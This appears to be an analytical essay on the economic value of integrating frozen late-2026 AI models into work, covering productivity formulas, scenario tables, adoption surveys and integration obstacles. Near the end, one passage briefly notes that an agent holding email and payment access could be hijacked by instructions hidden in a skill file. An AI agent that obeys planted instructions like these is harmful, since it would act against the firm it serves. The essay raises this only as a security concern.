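Self-reports are more useful for tracking change than for measuring its size. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which probably means the newer model helped them more. Programmers' choices can also be more informative than their estimates. In METR's second trial, some turned down $50 an hour rather than do half their work without AI. This shows that they value the tools, although one explained simply that he liked using them.

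## What would current models be worth if they were fully integrated into work?

The results from software firms reflect both better models and programmers learning to use the models they had. To separate these effects, suppose that every developer stopped training in late 2026, and the weights of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and every other model never changed again. People could still build any harness, supply any documents and tools, and reorganise their firms, taking as many decades as they liked. How much more would the economy produce?

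This is the strict version. A looser version would also let firms post-train existing base models on their own work.

Whether the result would count as transformative depends partly on how quickly it happens. Models that no longer improve can raise output to a new level, but they can't keep raising it forever. A 40% rise in GDP would add about 7 percentage points a year to growth if it took five years, and about 1 point if it took thirty. If there is no time limit on integration, the total rise in GDP is a better measure than the growth rate.

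There is no agreed threshold for calling AI transformative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year. That is a usable threshold, although it is well below the eventual effect of the industrial revolution, which multiplied incomes many times over.

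### Frozen models or frozen algorithms?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken said that even if AI progress totally stalled, we should expect AI to automate white-collar work within five years. His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed, provided that developers had enough of the right data. Their reason was that the data would cost little compared with the wages for the work. If a million people each earn $60,000 a year doing a job, their pay totals $60 billion a year, and $1 billion spent on data about that job would be less than 2% of that. Bricken thought this would be worth doing even if developers had to teach the model every task separately.

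But they were assuming that only the algorithms would be frozen, so new models could still be trained. When Patel asked what training he had in mind, Douglas described pre-training on recordings of people's screens, followed by reinforcement learning on long jobs with a clear result, such as whether a website stays up and people like it. That would produce new base models by existing methods. The claim therefore goes beyond even the looser version of the thought experiment, and is little evidence of what the models of 2025 could have done as they were.

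In the podcast's transcript, Douglas predicts a "drop-in white collar worker", meaning an AI system that could take over an office job much as a new employee would. Fortune (2025) quoted this as a "drop in white-collar workers", which made a forecast of what AI could do sound like a forecast of falling employment.

Mollick's claim in One Useful Thing that current models are already enough is closer to the strict version, because it concerns the models themselves.

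In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) calls the sceptics "the patient". They include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They expect AI to take decades to change work because models fail on unusual cases and don't learn well from the information in front of them, and because organisations change slowly. With unlimited time, organisations would be able to adapt, but current models would still have both weaknesses. They also still wouldn't learn on the job, which is Patel's objection.

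### How much work is within reach?

Most estimates start from ratings of which tasks within each job a language model could speed up. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. As Anthropic explains, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. According to Tawil, the study found that GPT-4, combined with current and likely future software, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46% of workers.

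These ratings are judgements about what ought to be possible. They also date from early 2023, so the raters had much weaker models in mind.

Anthropic compared the ratings with how people use Claude at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any individual occupation, at 75%. For 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, coverage was zero.

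The difference between 94% and 33% is a poor measure of the adoption gap. Anthropic gives only half weight to tasks that people do with Claude's help instead of handing them over, and it can't see people using other companies' models. But a task can count as covered even if most of the people who do it never use AI. Slow adoption by firms also doesn't explain the whole gap. The raters judged that a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic saw no one using Claude for this. It lists legal limits, special software and human checks among the possible reasons for such gaps.

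Tasks that a model could speed up without extra software make up 68% of Claude use, and tasks that need such software make up about 29%. If the ratings behind these figures are right, better harnesses could still make models useful for a good deal more work.

### The sum behind most estimates

Economists turn these shares into a gain for the whole economy by multiplying four numbers:

*gain in total productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of those done with AI × gain on each*

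Total productivity, which economists call "total factor productivity", is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, under which a saving on a task raises productivity in proportion to the task's share of all costs. If a task accounts for 5% of all costs, making it 10% cheaper raises productivity by about 0.5%.

The gain on each task is a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.30 means a worker gets about 35% more done in the same time, 0.45 means 57% more, and 0.80 means 2.2 times as much.

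In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects 20% of tasks by 2030, people use it for 20% of that work, and the gain is 30%. Multiplying these by labour's 60% share of income gives 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or about 0.7%. GDP rises more, by 1.6%, because firms also buy more machinery to do the work they automate.

Acemoglu's calculation inspired much of this literature, and Korinek and colleagues say the modest scenario's effect on GDP is only slightly larger than his estimate. *AI Economics* (2026) describes his slightly different version of the third number as the share of affected tasks where AI would be cost-effective in practice. That share could stay low even if every firm wanted to use AI.

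### Anthropic's estimate from 100,000 conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* uses the same approach but reaches a far higher figure. The researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in a sample of conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude cut this by about 80%, making people about five times as fast, a logarithmic gain of 1.6.

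Applied to the whole economy, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade, leaving productivity about 20% higher than it would otherwise be. TIME reports the same result as a 1.1% annual gain in total productivity. The two figures are consistent. Once firms have added machinery to match, output per worker rises by the total productivity gain divided by labour's share of income, which is 0.6 here, and 1.1 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.8.

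The gain per task can't explain the whole difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's. *AI Economics* says that it does, since Acemoglu relied on controlled experiments. But a rise of 1.1% a year is about 11% over a decade, roughly 15 times the 0.7% in the modest scenario, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate. A gain per task of 1.6 is only about five times a gain of 0.30. Anthropic must also be counting more work as done with AI, and its researchers say they did not account for the rate of adoption.

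They also ignored future improvements in models. Both omissions make the figure a poor forecast but suit the thought experiment, which assumes full adoption of models that never improve.

The estimate is probably too high even for that purpose. It leaves out time people spend on a task outside the conversation, such as checking the answer. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the savings may not apply to similar work they keep for themselves. The first estimate also didn't account for failures. When Anthropic later factored in how often Claude succeeds, the gain fell to 1.0–1.2 percentage points a year, according to The Decoder, or 10% to 13% over a decade.

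Claude's success also depends partly on the people using it. When businesses call Claude from their own software, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, where users can correct it as they go, Anthropic estimates that it would succeed half the time on tasks of about 19 hours. Integration that removes the user may therefore lose some of the benefit.

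### Which scenarios for 2030 need better models?

Korinek and colleagues run one model of the economy with three sets of inputs, to which they assign no probabilities. The table compares each set with their assessment of conditions in mid-2026.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
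| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Total productivity, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

By these figures, AI did just 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026 (14% × 10%).

None of the scenarios holds model capability fixed. The modest one comes closest, because the gain per task stays at 0.30 and only the use of AI spreads. In the substantial scenario, the gain rises from 0.35 to 0.45, which better harnesses and more practice might achieve without better models. In the extreme scenario, it rises from 0.45 to 0.80, which allows for much better models, including any gains from AI improving itself.

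In the extreme scenario, most of the productivity increase comes from AI's share of all work growing from 1.4% to 30%, rather than from better models. If the gain stayed at 0.45, total productivity would still rise by about 8%, instead of 13%. Reaching half of all tasks might itself require better models, but Korinek and colleagues took that figure from near the top of Eloundou's range, which raters set with GPT-4 and the software around it in mind.

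### Full use of the models of late 2026

If people used AI for every task it can usefully do, the two uncertain inputs to an estimate of its value would be how many such tasks there are and how much AI helps with each.

Recent benchmark results suggest that the gain can be large on some work. On GDPval, GPT-5 would have made an expert only 1.12 times as fast after counting checking and rework, because 39% of its attempts were good enough. Tawil reports that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professionals on 83% of tasks. If checking takes as long as before, the same calculation gives 109 + 5 + 0.17 × 404, or about 183 minutes per task instead of 404. This would make the expert 2.2 times as fast, a gain of 0.79, so a model that already exists would give almost exactly the gain in the extreme scenario.

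However, the estimate applies to well-specified office tasks with all the files supplied. In the same calculation, producing and checking an attempt takes 114 minutes, or 28% of the time the expert would need alone, so the expert loses time if fewer than 28% of attempts are good enough. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. At that rate, a freelancer would be better off without it, unless they could reject the failures at a glance, as they might with a badly drawn picture.

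The simple sum overstates large gains because it ignores bottlenecks between tasks. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so even with very large gains on some tasks, the rest limit the economy. If AI does a share *s* of all tasks with a gain of *a* on each, total productivity in their fuller formula rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6*s*(1 − *e*^(−*a*/2)))². The table shows the effect of full use under both methods, with logarithms converted to percentages.

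| Assumption about current models | Share of tasks done with AI | Gain per task | Simple sum | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks, lower gain from trials | 20% | 0.30 | +4% | +3% |
| Many tasks, lower gain from trials | 50% | 0.30 | +9% | +9% |
| Many tasks, GPT-5.4's gain on GDPval | 50% | 0.79 | +27% | +23% |
| Many tasks, Claude's estimates of time saved | 50% | 1.6 | +62% | +43% |
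| Many tasks, done at no cost | 50% | Unlimited | Unlimited | +104% |

The last row shows how much bottlenecks matter. Even if AI did half of all work for nothing, total productivity would only about double.

Between mid-2026 and full use, the input that changes most is the share of affected work done with AI, which rises tenfold. At full use, the value of current models depends about equally on whether AI can do 20% or 50% of tasks and whether the gain is 0.30 or 0.79.

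The third row is probably too optimistic because it applies the gain from GDPval to half of all work, including jobs with missing information, unwritten rules and results that are hard to check. The second row uses a gain closer to those found in trials of people using AI in their jobs, but many of those trials used older models. If AI can help with half of all tasks, a fair estimate for the strict version lies between the two rows. If it can help with only a fifth, the gain may be just a few per cent.

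In the three scenarios, GDP rises 2.3 to 2.7 times as much as total productivity. At a similar ratio, a productivity gain of 9% to 23% would make GDP roughly a fifth to three fifths larger. That is a very large gain from existing models, equal to 9 to 24 years of ordinary growth at 2% a year. It would exceed the extreme scenario's threshold in all but roughly the lowest third of the range. Growth figures would look transformative, however, only if the gain arrived within a few years.

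### New products, reorganised firms and research

The sum counts only savings on existing tasks. It excludes work that nobody would have attempted without AI, such as the port of Bun to a new programming language. Korinek and colleagues also leave out what people gain from using AI at home, most of which GDP doesn't count.

Reorganising a firm around AI can save more time than the total saved on individual tasks. Tawil cites a trial at Procter & Gamble in which individual employees with AI performed as well as teams without it on product development problems. A task-by-task estimate would include the hours each person saved on writing and analysis, but could miss the time saved on meetings and handovers when one person does the work of a team.

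Other omissions make the estimate too high. Tawil expects people to go on checking AI's work in law, medicine and finance, and licensing rules to reserve some professional work for humans. These limits remain unless the rules change. The sum also assumes that the gain per task lasts, but a frozen model's knowledge would become increasingly outdated. By 2040 it would have to look up every law, product and programming language introduced in the previous 14 years, and on CL-bench the best model solved only about a quarter of tasks that depended on unfamiliar material.

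Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect from faster research, though it could in principle outweigh all of this because new ideas keep raising output after adoption is complete. They assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, that ideas get harder to find, and that physical work such as experiments holds research back. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. If research stayed at that higher level for decades, the stock would end up about 10% larger.

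They call their figures for research a lower bound because their model leaves out some ways that research and automation can speed each other up. Freezing the AI models rules out the most powerful of these, in which AI helps build better AI. The others remain possible, since a frozen model could still help design better robots or cheaper chips, which would let it do more work.

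## Why is integration slow, and can AI agents shorten it?

Estimates of the value of fully integrated AI leave out the work of integrating it, which most firms have barely started. Some researchers expect this work to take decades, as it did with electricity. Others expect AI agents to do much of it, or to become so capable that firms have little integration left to do.

### Many firms use AI, but few use it for much

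Between 17% and 20% of American firms surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 said they had used AI in some part of their business in the last two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* follows the same survey to early October, when the share was 24.6%. If the share kept rising at the same pace, about 8 percentage points a year, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029.

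Changes to the survey question make longer comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Among firms with 250 or more employees, about 12% said yes to that question in September 2025. About 30% said yes to the broader question that replaced it by February 2026, and 40.7% by October. An executive order then made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which may confuse some respondents.

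Other surveys find much more use, partly because their respondents differ. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which over a third of respondents work at firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs programme. The table compares these surveys with *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

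| Survey | Firms using AI at all | A stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 18% | About 8% use it in more than three business functions |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | About 10% report any effect on employment or productivity |
| Goldman Sachs alumni | 86% | 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 89% | 40% of large firms and 22% of smaller ones are scaling up agents |

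Individual workers may also use AI without their employer's involvement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41% of people used generative AI for work, while about 18% of firms said they used AI. Some of the gap exists because large firms use AI more. The 18% figure, which comes from the Census, rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

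The share of large firms scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of smaller firms doing so hardly changed. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents say AI has made them personally more productive, but only 37% credit it with any of their firm's earnings, about the same as a year earlier. Light use could explain much of this gap. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them only about 4% of a 40-hour week.

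Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly accurately, but not its effect on the size of their workforce. In the Census survey, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and 20.6% to 25% actually were. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

### OpenAI's heavy users

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers each month by the tokens its models generate per active user. In June 2026, firms in the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. All of them had access to the same models, but the heavy users had done more to integrate them. In a given week, 19% of their active users ran skills, the written procedures described earlier, compared with 3% at typical firms.

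Access to a model doesn't lead to heavy use on its own. But the figures, like OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens, measure use rather than productivity, so they don't show that the leading firms get 8.3 times as much done. An agent writes far more text per job than a chatbot, so a firm could multiply its token count by moving a few long jobs to an agent. Among OpenAI's business customers, its agent Codex already produced 64% of tokens. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents say that operating costs limit their firm's use of AI, so more tokens are not always worth buying.

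### Electric motors and the J-curve

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work instead of the shafts. Redesigning factories this way took more than forty years, according to Tawil. The economic historian Paul David made electrification a standard comparison for computers, which also took decades to affect productivity statistics.

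A firm that gives an agent one step in an old process is much like the owner who replaced only the engine. If the agent drafts a contract in two minutes but it then waits a week for four signatures, the customer hardly notices the faster drafting.

Redesigning the process costs money before it brings any in. Employees spend time writing down procedures, cleaning up data and retraining colleagues. Their wages count as a cost, but the new way of working, though an investment, doesn't count as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls this pattern a J-curve, and Microsoft describes it as a dip before the payoff.

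Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and some of them stop producing to redesign the process. The last column counts each worker's year of redesign as one unit.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Units per production worker | Measured output | Output including redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 104.5 |
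| 3 | 5 | 1.15 | 109.3 | 114.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 125 | 125 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although everyone works as hard as before. By the end of year 3, the firm has made about 6 units fewer than if it had changed nothing, and it makes up the loss about three months into year 4. After that, the statistics overstate the improvement, because the 25% gain is partly a return on 25 worker-years of redesign that nobody recorded as investment.

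The flat earnings in McKinsey's survey could be the bottom of a J-curve, in which large gains follow a period with none. They could equally mean that AI helps individuals a little and will never do much for most firms. The J-curve theory is hard to test early because earnings would be flat at this stage under either explanation.

One partial test is whether firms that redesign their work do better. Tinkoff and colleagues identify 92 "high performers", respondents who attribute at least 5% of their firm's earnings to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them say their firms have fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the 1,429 other respondents. Still, most respondents who reported a redesign were not high performers: only about 68 of roughly 425 were, or 16%, compared with about 2% of those who reported no redesign.

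Redesign may well help, but successful firms can also afford to do more of it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that public companies that adopted its business product had more assets, staff and research spending than those that did not.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but "on the timescale of decades". In Tawil's account, their side of the debate points to obstacles that a more capable model does not automatically remove.

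Safety is one reason integration is slow. In medicine or transport, developers have to find out how a system behaves in rare situations before anyone can rely on it, which is why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor found that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains in reliability, so people still have to check all of an AI system's work.

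Institutions also slow integration. A firm's data may sit in dozens of old programs that store it in incompatible formats. Courts have not settled who pays when an AI system makes an expensive mistake, and licensing rules reserve some tasks in medicine, law and finance for qualified people. Firms also have to reorganise and decide who is responsible for an agent's work.

This case is weaker where it depends on the limits of current models. Tawil's evidence that AI can't do complex work includes Claude Opus 4.6's low score on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5 nearly quadrupled that score within months. More reliable models would also need less checking. But licensing and liability rules would remain even if a model never made a mistake.

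### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner agrees that current models take a lot of tedious work to integrate. He thinks better models will arrive before firms finish that work. Firms would need to change very little to employ his "drop-in remote worker", the AI colleague described earlier. The economic effect would then come as a sudden jump, which he calls a "sonic boom".

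Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign a factory, AI agents can do some of their own integration. Suppose a firm's billing and accounting programs use different customer numbers. An agent could write a program that matches the two lists, or open both programs on screen and copy the details across, as a clerk would. GPT-6 Astra can already use ordinary programs and a browser, so a firm doesn't always need a special connection for each program. New firms can avoid redesign by building their processes around AI from the start, and competition from them may force older firms to change faster.

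There are early signs in 2026 that AI agents may shorten integration. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents say their firm has decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. OpenAI reports that engineers at Virgin Atlantic now restructure old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks, though this is a supplier's account of a satisfied customer. Agents are also spreading beyond programmers. OpenAI says the number of people in legal departments who use Codex each week grew 108-fold from February, but it doesn't publish the starting number, which was probably very small.

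### Which obstacles can an agent remove?

McKinsey found that about 43% of large firms were experimenting with or piloting agents in 2025, and that the share scaling them up rose by 13 percentage points over the following year. If the additional firms all came from that 43%, about three in ten began scaling within a year, and at that rate half would do so within about two years. This estimate is rough, because the respondents were not all the same in both years and a firm counts as scaling if it does so in just one function. Still, two years is far quicker than electrification, though slow compared with the release of new models.

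A drop-in worker should help small firms most, because they have no technical department to do the integration. Their lack of progress with agents suggests that the agents of mid-2026 were not drop-in workers. The survey ended in June, so it cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra has changed this.

The table gives my judgement of what agents can do about the main obstacles.

| Obstacle | What an agent can do | What people still have to do |
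|---|---|---|
| Old, incompatible software | Write converters, or use the programs on screen | Decide which of two conflicting records is right |
| Unwritten procedures | Question staff and draft instructions | Notice what the draft leaves out |
| Permissions and security | List the access it needs and test for weaknesses | Grant the access and accept the risk |
| Liability and licensing | Keep records and prepare documents | Change the law, or sign for the work |
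| Job design | Propose a new process | Agree to it, and retrain or move staff |

In an article for *The Economist*, Mollick blamed cautious IT departments and management for holding AI back. Microsoft replied that firms can't use agents widely without controls on their identity and access, and a record of what they did. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view because it sells software for this. But OpenAI says that its heaviest business users set clear rules for what agents may see and do, so controls don't seem to prevent heavy use. Bureaucracy also can't explain much of the slow progress among the small businesses Goldman Sachs surveyed. Three quarters of the owners who use AI have no formal policy on how employees may use it, yet few have fully integrated it.

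The security risk won't disappear when models improve, because the access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage. An agent that can read a firm's email and pay its invoices is a far more attractive target than a chatbot. An attacker might hijack it through instructions hidden in a skill file, as in the experiment Chalef and colleagues cited.

A new employee can get access to company systems within days because firms have established ways to hold a person responsible. They can check references, ask for a licence, dismiss the employee or take them to court. None of this works for an AI model, so the firm has to answer for the model's mistakes. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would avoid most of the technical work of integration but much less of the legal and managerial work.

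Reorganisation can be quick when managers make time for it. Microsoft took product teams off their normal priorities for three weeks so they could map their work from end to end and learn to do it differently. Microsoft doesn't report how much more the teams produced afterwards, and most firms would struggle to spare whole teams for three weeks.

I expect agents to cut the technical part of integration from years to months in much office work, and the rest to take several years in established firms. That is slower than the "sonic boom" requires, but much faster than electrification. Hospitals, banks and law firms will probably take longest, because they work under rules they can't change by themselves.

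### If the better model comes first

A firm that expects a drop-in worker soon, meaning a model that needs almost no integration, has a reason not to integrate today's models. Suppose integration would cost $3 million, take a year and then save $2 million a year. The firm would break even two and a half years after starting. If the drop-in worker arrived before then, the firm would have done better to wait.

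Some of the work would carry over to the new model. If the firm spent half of the $3 million on clean data, written procedures and access rules that any agent needs, it would break even on the rest after a year and nine months. Integration is therefore a safer investment when it doesn't depend on one model's weaknesses.

The same reasoning weakens the argument that untapped capability is a reason to expect transformative AI soon. Suppose firms need ten years to integrate today's models fully. If a better model arrives in four years and takes two to integrate, the large economic effect comes in year six, and the unused ability of today's models does little to bring it forward. If the better model takes eight years to integrate, its effect would come in year twelve, so today's models would produce a large effect sooner, but only after ten years.

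Untapped capability brings the date forward substantially only if firms can integrate today's models faster than developers can build and deploy models that need less integration. It matters most if progress in AI stalls, because firms would then have no better model to wait for. If progress continues, a firm might replace its partly integrated 2026 agents with a new model in 2028 and record a single gain in productivity. Its accounts would not show how much of that gain the old agents could have delivered.
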